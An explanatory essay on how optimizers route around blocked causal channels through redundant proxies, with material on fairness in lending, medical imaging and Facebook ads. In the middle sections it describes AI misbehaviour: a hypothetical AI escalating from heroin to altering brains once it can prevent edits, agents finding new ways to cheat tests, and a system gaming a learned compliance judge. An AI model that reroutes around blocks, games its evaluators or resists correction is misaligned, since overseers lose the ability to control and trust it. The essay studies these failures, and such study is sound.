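# How optimizers route around blocked causal channels through redundant proxies

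## What it means to block a channel, and when an optimizer finds another

Channel blocking is a way to make an automated system safe or fair by closing one of the causal routes through which it takes in information or acts on the world. For example, a bank drops race from the data that its lending model receives. The operator of a recommender, a program that picks the posts each user sees, rewrites the program's objective so that changing users' opinions doesn't raise its score. A software company locks the test files that a coding agent could otherwise edit to make its work pass. After each change, the system still searches for whatever scores best, and the designer relies on the search not finding another route to the same result.

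Such a system is an *optimizer*, which is any process that searches for what scores best on an objective, such as a learning algorithm, a planning agent or evolution. A *channel* is a causal path by which one variable affects another. It can carry information into a decision, as when a lending model reads an applicant's race, or carry influence out of one, as when a post changes a reader's mind. A *block* is any measure a designer takes to stop a system from using a channel. An optimizer uses a channel only because doing so improves its score, so the success of a block depends both on how firmly it closes that channel and on how much the remaining channels can improve the score.

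### Two routes through one graph

Whether another channel exists depends on the causal structure, which is usually drawn as a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example for a recommender. The program chooses posts (D), the posts shift the user's opinion (O), and both the posts and the opinion affect how much the user clicks (U). Two directed paths, or chains of arrows that all point forward, lead from D to U. One runs straight from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. The other passes through opinion, because polarizing posts can shift the user's opinion in a way that makes their clicks easier to predict. The designers in the example welcome the direct path but object to the one through opinion.

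The graph represents a structural causal model, which gives each variable a function that computes its value from its parents in the graph, plus a random term for everything the model leaves out. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. This changes the variables downstream of X but not those upstream.

The difference between intervening and observing affects where a designer has to look for open channels. *Causality: a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of a lawn sprinkler that is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30% chance of doing so if it is off. Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59%, but someone who paints the grass green has no reason to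 change that probability. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in a later post in the same series, information can travel either way along a causal arrow, while influence travels only forward. A designer can therefore find the routes by which a decision affects the world by following the arrows forward from the decision. The routes by which a fact can reach a decision are harder to list, because any effect of the fact, and anything that shares a cause with it, may reveal it.

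The same mathematics can isolate what one channel contributes. In the recommender graph, Everitt and colleagues write U with the subscript O_d for the clicks that would result if the user saw the default post but held the opinion that some other post d would have produced. They call this a "nested counterfactual". Any difference from the ordinary number of clicks must have come through opinion. An arrow in the graph doesn't guarantee such a difference, since a function's output may not depend on every input. The graph shows which channels could carry an effect, and the functions determine how much each one carries.

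### What makes a variable a proxy

A *proxy* is a variable that can substitute for another because the two are correlated or lead to the same result. For example, zip code can substitute for race in a lending model, and one drug can substitute for another in a plan to make people feel good.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks down the many definitions in use for proxies that carry information. They all share an element Tschantz calls capacity, which is how accurately the proxy P can recreate the target T. Capacity comes in degrees and can be measured in so many ways that an auditor looking for it could find some in a great many features. Features that look harmless individually may also recreate T in combination. Tschantz therefore adds three further elements. A model may use P, which is a causal claim about how its output arises. That use may be consequential, meaning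 that it brings about an association between the output and T. And P may be *substituting* for T, meaning that the model uses P because it does not use T. Substitution matters most to someone installing a block, because in that case the block itself causes the model to use the proxy.

Rich data contains many proxies because of *redundant encoding*, the presence of the same information in several variables. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists discrimination through redundant encodings among the practices that a sound definition of fairness should rule out. Its own definition requires a classifier to give similar people similar distributions over outcomes, under a publicly debated measure of similarity. This requirement applies whatever data the classifier has, so it does not rely on withholding any.

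### Where a block can act

Designers have four main kinds of block at their disposal, and each cuts the graph in a different place.

Deleting an input removes only the arrow from that variable to the decision. In a second example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, but not their race. The example assumes that race influences which high school a student attends, and that the school influences the quality of their education and therefore their grades. The best predictor therefore still responds to race through the school. It stops doing so only if the university also withholds the school, which removes any legitimate information the school provided about preparation.

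Erasing information from a representation acts one step later than deleting input columns. A representation is the internal numbers that a model computes from its inputs on the way to an answer. An engineer who erases race from it tries to remove whatever the inputs jointly reveal about race, without having to identify the columns that reveal it. The engineer no longer risks overlooking a column, but the erasing method may leave behind information about race in forms it does not detect.

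Changing the objective leaves every causal path in place but removes the reward for using one of them. The recommender no longer scores better for shifting opinions, but it can still shift them by accident. Researchers analyze such changes with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark an agent's decisions and its utility.

Forbidding an action removes some of an optimizer's options but leaves its goal and search process unchanged. The prohibition may be a physical lock, a rule or a penalty. A penalty is the weakest of these because a large enough gain can outweigh it. All three apply to an action as someone described it, and another action outside that description may lead to the same result.

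### Residual effect and rerouting

An unwanted effect can survive a block for two reasons. The open channels may have been carrying part of it all along, which is the *residual effect*. Or the optimizer may have increased its use of the open channels because of the block, which is *rerouting*. An invented example with two channels shows how much residual effect and rerouting can differ.

Suppose a recommender can raise clicks by stoking users' anger or their fears. Let x₁ ≥ 0 be the effort it puts into anger and x₂ ≥ 0 the effort it puts into fear, and let the effect on clicks be 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂. The designer would consider both routes manipulative but has noticed only the anger route, and blocks it, so x₁ = 0.

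Assume first that the recommender has one unit of effort to divide between anger and fear. Anger has a larger effect per unit, so before the block the recommender puts all its effort into anger and the effect is 0.6. After the block it puts all its effort into fear and the effect is 0.5, which is 83% of the original. None of this effect is residual, because the recommender was not using fear before the block.

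If each channel now has its own penalty, x₁²/2 and x₂²/2, and the recommender maximizes the effect minus the penalties, it raises each effort until a small increase would add as much to the penalty as to the effect. This gives x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, for an effect of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.61. Blocking anger doesn't change the penalty or return for fear, so x₂ stays at 0.5 and the effect falls to 0.25, which is 41% of the original, all of it residual.

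Most real cases probably lie between these. Adding a term c·x₁x₂ to the cost function represents how much the channels compete. Effort on one channel raises the marginal cost of effort on the other when c is positive and lowers it when c is negative.

| Costs | x₁, x₂ before | Effect before | Effect after | Share surviving | Residual | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit to divide | 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 83% | 0 | 0.50 |
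| Competing (c = 0.5) | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Separate (c = 0) | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 41% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mutually helpful (c = −0.5) | 1.13, 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.25 | 21% | 0.53 | −0.28 |

The bottom row shows that a block can work better than its designer intended. Where anger makes fear easier to exploit, blocking anger also reduces the use of fear.

The economics behind the table comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies how to pay workers with several duties. Their leading case is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. If the teacher's cost depends only on the total attention given to all tasks, better pay for drilling basic skills draws attention away from teaching curiosity and creative thinking. The shift depends on the cross-partial derivative of the cost function, which is c in the recommender example.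 As long as the recommender uses both channels, a small increase in the reward on anger changes the use of fear by −c/(1 − c²) times that increase. When c is zero, an employer can set the pay for each task without regard to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving competing tasks to different people. By analogy, a designer who fears rerouting might split a system's work so that the channels no longer draw on the same budget. Their model concerns employees and pay, though, so it doesn't establish how well this remedy would work for software.

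Statistical models show the same contrast, though they have no effort to divide between channels. Tschantz imagines a classifier that only has to reach a certain accuracy and can get there with either T or P, where P costs more to obtain. It will use T if allowed and switch to P only if T is forbidden, so its use of P is entirely rerouting. Other learning algorithms spread weight over every feature that helps. In one of Tschantz's examples, ridge regression, a standard method that discourages large coefficients, gives two equally informative features a coefficient of 0.5 each, but gives either one a coefficient of 1 if it is offered alone. Deleting one feature therefore raises the other's coefficient from 0.5 to 1, so only half of the final weight is a response to the deletion.

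Testing a block on a frozen system measures only the residual effect. Rerouting shows up only after the system has had a chance to learn or plan with the block in place. Hammond and colleagues separate interventions to which an agent can adapt its policy from interventions to which it cannot. If the recommender with one unit of effort is frozen before the anger channel is cut, the measured effect is zero and the block looks perfect. If the recommender can then optimize again, the effect is 0.5. With separate costs, the frozen and adaptive tests both give 0.25. An auditor faces the same choice of test in an experiment Tschantz describes, which removes P from the data. Keeping the old model shows what that model does with P, while retraining shows what the algorithm does without it.

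### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), has argued that we should expect capable agents to reroute. He makes the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. If an agent rates plan X highest, and its programmers add a penalty that they believe covers X and everything like it, the agent may then prefer the plan closest to X that escapes the penalty.

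The entry gives an example in which programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, defined over states of the human brain. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers add computing power, the AI can conceive of a wider range of plans and begins planning to administer heroin. They notice in time and penalize any event in which the AI gives people heroin by 100 units of utility. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to use cocaine instead. After the programmers penalize every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, the AI starts considering research into a new drug that no schedule lists.

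After some work, the programmers define and penalize a broader category, the AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay humans to do it. They extend the penalty to involuntary drugging by anyone, with an exception so that the AI does not try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals, and it plans an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. They penalize persuasion too. The AI goes back to the landladies' garbage, and all seems well until it is capable enough to prevent further edits. It then finds that it can alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

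In round i, the agent has a utility function Uᵢ, and the best attainable plan under it, Xᵢ, is one the programmers dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ to get Uᵢ₊₁, under which the agent chooses an acceptable plan. When more plans become available to the agent, Uᵢ₊₁ has a new optimum that differs from Xᵢ by about as much as is needed to avoid Pᵢ. The acceptable behavior in between is the dangerous part, because in each round it gives the programmers evidence that the penalty worked.

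The word "nearest" may be stronger than the argument needs. Neighbors of X are likely successors because they tend to share whatever made X score well, but the optimizer will choose a quite different plan if it scores higher. The important number for the designer is the ratio of the best remaining plan's score to the blocked plan's score, which was 0.5 over 0.6 in the single-budget example. If there were a hundred channels instead of two, with returns between 0.55 and 0.6, closing any ninety-nine of them would still leave over 91% of the original effect.

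Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem. One is that the process that recommended X must be a search that can recommend something similar once X is gone. An agent that chooses actions for their consequences meets this condition, and so do other kinds of search.

The domain must also be rich, meaning that it allows so many complicated plans around X that no one can be sure of having described them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in this sense. If an agent's utility function penalizes playing in the center, a programmer can check all nine squares and confirm that none works strategically almost like the center while falling outside the definition of "center", so the block holds. A ban on heroin can't be checked this way, because chemistry and human institutions contain a great many near-equivalents.

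Finally, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they value in the domain. Chess is too complex for anyone to list all the good moves, but chess programs do not need endless patches, because the rules define exactly which final positions count as wins. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a review of inventive play by machines, supports this precondition. It credits the same kind of search with well-known surprises such as the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo and the outsized bets of the poker program Libratus, and says that such creativity can turn into reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward, when the objective only roughly matches what people care about. An exact goal protects against a misdirected search but does not make a weak search strong. Arbital gives the example of an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons.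 If the programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons.

The entry cites human behavior as evidence that the argument applies outside thought experiments. When a legislature outlaws a profitable practice, and those who profited expect no punishment for obeying only the letter of the law, they very often adopt a practice that barely complies. Recent AI agents provide more direct evidence. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that when developers block one way of cheating on a test, agents often look for another, sometimes a more drastic one.

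A single penalty that covers the whole bad category would be hard to specify, Yudkowsky argues, because the category is simple only in human language. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes has an extremely complicated boundary. The instruction "make people happy, but not in some weird worthless way" packs a lot of information about human values into "worthless", and a few patches or labeled examples are unlikely to convey it. He concludes that an AI should work within a conservative set of approved strategies, not everything conceivable minus a list of prohibitions, because the latter space keeps growing as the AI becomes more capable.

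A less drastic proposal is to have the machine learn from the patches. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds a prohibition each time. The post suggests letting the robot infer what the prohibitions have in common, in the hope that rules about vases, cats and paintings might eventually yield "Don't imprison small children." One commenter found the original problem artificial, since a child scolded for breaking a white vase does not conclude that breaking other vases is allowed. Another noted that neural networks tend to learn smooth, simple rules before ones full of exceptions, which favors "don't break vases". The most telling objection is that this preference for simplicity helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If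 a human rewards the machine by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits all the data. The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Arbital that the argument was basically sound, but he doubted that it described anything worth building. He thought a system that maximizes some goal while an ad hoc penalty rules out a few bad solutions was "totally doomed" for many other reasons as well. He reasoned that if people cannot write down what they want, they have to build a system that does not maximize something written down. He therefore saw the problem as an argument against one family of designs, and expected reasonable researchers to work on designs that succeed or that fail for subtler reasons.

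Yudkowsky tried to locate any remaining disagreement with Christiano by asking whether advanced agents will take the maximum of anything over a rich space of options. He expected that they will. He supposed Christiano would say no and point to approval-directed agents, which choose the actions an overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing a goal of their own. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would turn out to be maximizing after all, once someone spelled out how they worked.

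Christiano's forecast of what people will build looks too optimistic. *RLVP* (2026) is a training recipe that rewards an agent for the outcome and penalizes it for forbidden steps along the way, which amounts to a goal minus a penalty. The goal is hard to leave out because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. With the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every training run. The complete recipe, which adds credit for compliance and demonstrations of compliant behavior, reached high success with almost no violations. The penalties in *RLVP* are less ad hoc than those in the happiness story because a program can verify whether a forbidden step occurred, but the rules may still miss some harmful routes.

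Some formal work also supports patching as a continuing practice. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent in a world of limited resources whose reward includes only some of the things its principal cares about. The paper gives conditions under which optimizing any such reward indefinitely drives the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low, and shows that letting the principal update the reward over time can lead to better results. Yudkowsky would probably accept this for an agent that accepts updates, but his story depends on the agent no longer accepting them at some point.

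Whether a system can avoid maximizing a flawed standard is still in dispute. Replacing a written list of prohibitions with a learned or human judge of good behavior answers the objection that nobody can write the list. But if the system searches widely for whatever the judge rates highest, the judge's mistakes become the open channels. *RLVP* reports a small example in which replacing the verifiable check with a learned judge of compliance led the system to game the judge instead. Christiano's position depends on a design in which the search puts less pressure on the judge than that, while Yudkowsky's depends on the pressure returning in any system capable enough to be useful.

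## Removing a variable from a model's inputs

The simplest way to try to block a variable's influence is to remove it from the model's inputs. A lender that doesn't want race to affect its decisions, for example, can remove race from the data before training its model. This approach, called *fairness through unawareness*, is easy to implement and verify. It also fits anti-classification, a principle behind much of US anti-discrimination law, which holds that institutions should not base decisions on race. But if race predicts repayment, variables correlated with race will usually help predict repayment too.

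### How the weight on a proxy changes

Suppose the lender predicts a repayment score Y from a protected attribute A and one other variable Z, such as a measure of the applicant's neighborhood. To keep the algebra short, let all three have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between A and Z. The best linear model that uses both is

Y = b_A·A + b_Z·Z + e,

where the error e is uncorrelated with A and Z. If the lender drops A, the best weight on Z alone is the covariance of Y and Z, because Z has variance 1:

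Cov(Y, Z) = b_A·Cov(A, Z) + b_Z·Var(Z) + Cov(e, Z) = b_Z + ρb_A.

The weight on Z therefore moves from b_Z to b_Z + ρb_A. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. A researcher estimating the effect of neighborhoods on repayment would treat it as an error, but it improves predictions, so training a model only to predict will add it to the weight.

The covariance between the predictions and A measures how strongly the model's output follows A. With both variables in the model, it is b_A + ρb_Z. After the deletion, it is ρ(b_Z + ρb_A), or ρb_Z + ρ²b_A. The first term is the residual effect. The second is rerouting, which restores a fraction ρ² of the direct effect that the lender tried to remove. If b_A is 0.4, b_Z is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, the weight on Z doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The covariance with A falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and half of that 0.2 comes from rerouting.

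Deletion can also strengthen the association with A. Suppose b_A is 0.2 but b_Z is −0.6, so that A offsets part of the harm that Z does to the group. Deleting A then changes the association from −0.1 to −0.25. A lender could avoid the change in Z's weight by keeping A during training and neutralizing it at decision time, but that would no longer be unawareness.

### How weak proxies add up

A real lender keeps many variables. When A is removed, the model in effect replaces it with the best estimate that the other variables allow. The fraction of A's direct effect that returns is the share of A's variance that this estimate explains, which is ρ² with one proxy and can be much larger with k proxies.

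Let each proxy be Zᵢ = ρA + √(1−ρ²)·εᵢ, where the noise terms εᵢ have variance 1 and are independent of A and of each other. Since the proxies are equally good, the best linear guess uses their average. The average still has covariance ρ with A, but its variance is only ρ² + (1−ρ²)/k, because independent noise partly cancels. The recoverable share is the squared covariance divided by the variance, which simplifies to

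kρ² / (1 + (k−1)ρ²).

If the noise terms have a pairwise correlation r, averaging can't cancel their common part. As the lender keeps more proxies, the recoverable share then levels off at ρ²/(ρ² + (1−ρ²)r). The table gives both cases for proxies that each have a correlation of 0.5 with A.

| Number of proxies | Share recovered, independent noise | Share recovered, noise correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
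| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 57% | 41% |
| 20 | 87% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 52% |
| No limit | 100% | 53% |

A lender who screened out every variable with a correlation above 0.6 would keep all hundred of these proxies. Deleting A would then accomplish almost nothing in the middle column, but would still keep out nearly half of the direct effect in the right-hand column. The right-hand column is probably closer to most real data, since income, home value and credit history all reflect wealth and so carry much of the same information.

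### Medical records

*How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos et al., 2023) tested how much this happens in practice, using US primary-care records from over 7.7 million patients, of whom about 5.2 million met the study's criteria. The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict each patient's self-reported race or ethnicity. The first model used only 21 features derived from names and neighborhoods. Later models added age, insurance, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures, for a total of 1,232 features. The researchers had chosen many of the diagnosis codes because they vary with race, which should have made redundancy easier to find.

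The additional features helped very little. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds a group's members without mislabeling other people, rose from 0.933 to 0.944, where 1 is perfect. When each racial group counted equally, the area rose from 0.585 to 0.621. Cheng and colleagues point out that the textbook argument for redundant encoding assumes independent features, and conclude that their own features were not independent signals of race.

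This is good evidence against the idea that more data always makes race easier to recover, but weaker evidence that deleting race works. The main comparison measures what medical features add to names and addresses. Without names and addresses, accuracy rose with each added group of features but never reached the level achieved with names and addresses alone. Medical data can still reveal a good deal about race when names and addresses are missing. In 2025, *Bias in vital signs?* reported that a model could distinguish Black from White patients using vital signs alone, with an AUC of 0.74, or 0.78 among patients matched on age. The AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

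A model can also reproduce much of the effect of race without confidently identifying anyone's race. At the usual threshold, the full model of Cheng and colleagues correctly labeled only 44% of Black patients, but its scores still ranked patients well by how likely they were to be Black (AUC 0.93). A lender's model can use such a ranking without assigning labels.

Intuition is a poor guide to which inputs carry information about a removed variable. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Boston mortgage applications by the legal scholar Talia Gillis, in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than zip codes did. A lender that dropped race and zip code, the better-known proxy, but kept the financial variables would still have the stronger proxies for race.

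### X-rays

In medical images, the variable may not be a separate input that can be removed. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The chest X-ray models remained accurate on data from hospitals that were not in their training data.

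The researchers first checked for obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images.

They then degraded the chest X-rays to see what would destroy the signal:

- **Resolution.** The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 × 160 pixels or more. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (2021), reports values above 0.60 even at 4 × 4 pixels, when no one could recognize a chest.
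- **Noise and blur.** Noisy images gave an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80 and blurred ones 0.64 to 0.72.
- **Filtering.** A filter that kept only coarse structure hurt performance once the images were visibly very degraded. With a filter that kept only fine texture, the models still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays.
- **Location.** Removing any one cell of a 3 × 3 grid made little difference, and one cell alone was usually almost as good as the whole image. Covering the regions that seemed most important to the model still left an AUC of at least 0.67.

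Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making such models "colorblind" by removing features could be impossible. Their degradation tests support this for the crude methods they tried, since the information is spread across the image and across levels of detail. The pixels act as many proxies, as columns do in tabular data.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging because it traces part of the signal to things a hospital could change or crop out. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares sets of radiology images, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological differences, such as how staff acquired the image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a 2025 study of heart MRI, found that models predicted race mostly from regions outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artifacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and was lower when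 they cropped tightly around it. Some kinds of scan also reveal less about race. Cheng and colleagues mention a study of heart ultrasound in which models identified age and sex but could not reliably identify race.

A model trained to diagnose disease may also ignore racial information that another model could extract. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a second model to predict race from its internal features. The second model's AUC was only 0.64 on images from the training source and 0.62 on an outside dataset. They also cite Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that single-disease models encoded race about as much as a network trained on ordinary photographs. That suggests the diagnostic models made little or no use of race. Gichoya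 and colleagues had suspected that such models used it more, because other studies had found that diagnostic models miss disease more often in Black patients. But according to Sutariya and Petersen, these gaps tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

Sutariya and Petersen then tried deleting parts of the image. Cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for predicting race on the outside dataset from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. Neither method changed race prediction much on images from the training source, so a hospital that tested them only on its own training source would probably conclude that they had no effect.

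### Where deletion helps

According to the formula b_Z + ρb_A, deleting the attribute A removes most of its direct effect when the remaining variables reveal little about A. Critics of unawareness sometimes overlook this and write as if deletion achieved nothing. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) compared models with and without a protected attribute on two US census datasets and one of Swiss job seekers. Deleting the attribute reduced the gap between groups in favorable classifications by 15% to 80%, while accuracy never fell by as much as 1%.

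In one of their examples, a model uses only education and sex to predict whether people in New York earn at least $50,000. With sex as an input, the model required an associate's degree for men to be classified favorably and a master's degree for women. Removing sex from the inputs gave everyone the same standard and lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9%. Sex had a large effect on the classifications because of the 50% cut-off. The model, a logistic regression, subtracts the same amount from every woman's score before converting it to a probability, and a modest subtraction reverses many decisions near the cut-off.

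In the census data, deleting race reduced the gap by around 20% at most, generally less than deleting sex did. Race may be easier to reconstruct from the other variables, or those variables may have accounted for more of the gap from the start. The experiment doesn't separate rerouting from the effect those variables already had.

### Facebook's audience-matching tool

The best-documented failure of unawareness in a large commercial system is Facebook's Special Ad Audiences, a modified version of its Lookalike Audiences tool. Lookalike Audiences takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and brokers exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. As part of the settlement a year later, Facebook agreed that for housing, credit and employment ads, the tool would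 no longer consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, the "interested in" field or zip code. The list included some well-known proxies as well as protected attributes. The modified tool still matched people on their online behavior.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, audited the change from outside. They compiled lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, gave each list to both tools, and showed the same ad for Google's search engine to the resulting audiences. A list of women produced an audience that was 96.1% women with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. A list of men produced an audience that was over 99% men with the old tool and over 95% with the new one. The gap in the share of women between the two audiences therefore shrank by about a tenth at most. Age followed the same pattern.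 Lists of 18-to-24-year-olds produced audiences with an average age of about 22, and lists of people aged 65 and over produced averages between 57 and 63. Facebook did not report the race of people who saw an ad, so the auditors estimated it separately and found that the new tool's audiences could skew by race too.

A list made up entirely of women is an extreme test, because finding people who resemble that list is nearly the same task as finding women. Reconstructing gender therefore helps the tool as much as it can. But the result was similar when the auditors used a more realistic list of Facebook's own employees, as an employer seeking similar candidates might. That audience skewed heavily toward men aged 25 to 34. Sapiezynski and colleagues saw the result as a natural consequence of how such systems work, and did not think that Facebook had broken the settlement or built the tool incorrectly.

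The audit also found a second route to the same outcome, which even a perfect audience tool would not have closed. Facebook's delivery system selects which members of an eligible audience see an ad. Given the same audience, balanced by age and gender, it showed an ad for artificial intelligence jobs mostly to young men and an ad for supermarket jobs mostly to middle-aged women.

The Justice Department brought its own case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022, alleging that Special Ad Audiences relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Meta agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads and to build a replacement for part of its delivery process. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum then available under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's overview.

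Meta's new Variance Reduction System takes nearly the opposite approach to unawareness. It compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who do see it, and works to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets for the end of that year. They covered the vast majority of housing ads, and Meta had to keep the difference to 10% or less in 91.7% of those ads for sex and 81.0% for race. An outside reviewer was to check compliance, with court oversight until June 27, 2026. Meta agreed to estimate race from surnames and geography, so the remedy relies on the same redundant encoding that undermines deletion. Because the system uses the eligible audience as its baseline, it can't correct an audience that was skewed from the start. Meta also had to remove housing-ad targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected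 characteristics.

### Which features count as proxies

A lender that wants to delete the proxies along with the attribute needs a definition of a proxy. Correlation alone is too broad, as Tschantz's account of capacity implies. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) require that some intermediate step in the model's computation be strongly associated with the protected attribute and causally influence the output.

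They illustrate the definition with a bank that knows applicants' zip codes, two of them mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank accepts applicants from the white zip codes and rejects those from the Black ones, it is using a proxy for race. If it accepts one white and one Black zip code, its rule has no association with race, although it could have inferred race from the same data. To hide its use of race, the bank could approve only applicants who are keen to borrow in the white zip codes and only those who are not in the Black zip codes. If half the applicants in each area are keen, approval rates are equal and an auditor who compares only outcomes will find no disparity, but someone who reads the program will find a step that sorts applicants by race.

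The association must hold in both directions, so the result of the step must predict race and race must predict the result. Datta and colleagues add this requirement because a large enough set of inputs will predict almost any protected attribute, and a one-way test would flag most machine-learning models. Their method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside auditors of a system like Facebook's don't have. It also needs a human judge, the "normative judgment oracle", to make the final decision on whether a given use of a proxy is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity.

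In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman considers what that judge should decide. She distinguishes between the practical problem of stopping a model from using proxies and the problem of saying what makes something a proxy at all. She calls the second the "hard proxy problem", a term she takes from the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, and groups existing answers to it into statistical, explanatory and intentional accounts.

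In the main statistical account, by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. In the regression above, that means b_Z is zero and the whole weight on Z is ρb_A. Their example is a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but whose model uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Hellman objects that this test doesn't count zip code as a proxy in a lending model, because zip code also reflects wealth and income and would help predict repayment even after controlling for race. A less strict version, based on the regression, would treat zip code as a proxy to the extent that its weight comes from ρb_A. A lender could then see how much of the weight is a concern, but would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

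Johnson and Hellman herself have proposed explanatory accounts, under which a variable's status as a proxy depends on whether a history of discrimination or injustice explains the connection. Zip code counts as a proxy for race under these accounts, but the support group probably doesn't count as a proxy, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

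US constitutional law relies on intention to identify proxies. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, when 97.7% of the veterans in question were men, the Supreme Court treated a feature as a proxy only if the decision-maker meant to use it to select for the protected trait. A learning algorithm has no such intention, so under this test a feature in a lender's model that happens to stand in for a protected trait is not a proxy. The test can also treat as proxies some features that a university chose for benign reasons. In a July 2025 memorandum, the US attorney general warned that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" violate federal law if an institution adopts them as proxies to advantage people with protected characteristics.

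Hellman argues that examining the word "proxy" can't settle the matter, because to call a feature a proxy is to say that decision-makers should treat it like the protected trait. Which features deserve that treatment depends on what makes discrimination wrong and why the law protects some traits and not others. In practice, someone using Prince and Schwarcz's test would delete the support group column and keep the zip code, while someone using the explanatory accounts would probably do the reverse.

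## Erasing a variable from a model's representation or training data

A lender can erase race from the model's representation instead of deciding which columns count as proxies. Researchers call this *concept erasure*. They test it with a probe, a second model trained to predict race from the edited representation. If the probe does no better than chance, this shows only that probes of that kind fail on that data. A guarantee of erasure therefore has to specify which probes and data it covers.

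### Training against an adversary

Early methods made erasure part of the model's training. An encoder turns each input into a representation, and a classifier uses the representation for the main task. Another network, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the same representation. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to reduce its error, and the encoder's weights to minimize the classifier's error minus the adversary's.

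Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this method on tweets. One of their models predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the protected attribute was the author's race, estimated from dialect and location. Without an adversary, a probe predicted race from the model's representation with 64.5% accuracy (chance is 50%). When the model was trained against an adversary, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, so the erasure looked complete. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Across four combinations of task and attribute, the new networks reached 56.0% to 63.1%.

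Adversarial training removed some of the information about race, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. This is probably because the encoder is trained only against the current adversary at each step. It can keep changing how it encodes race, so the adversary is always fitted to an earlier encoding. Once the encoder is frozen, the encoding stops changing and a new network has time to learn it.

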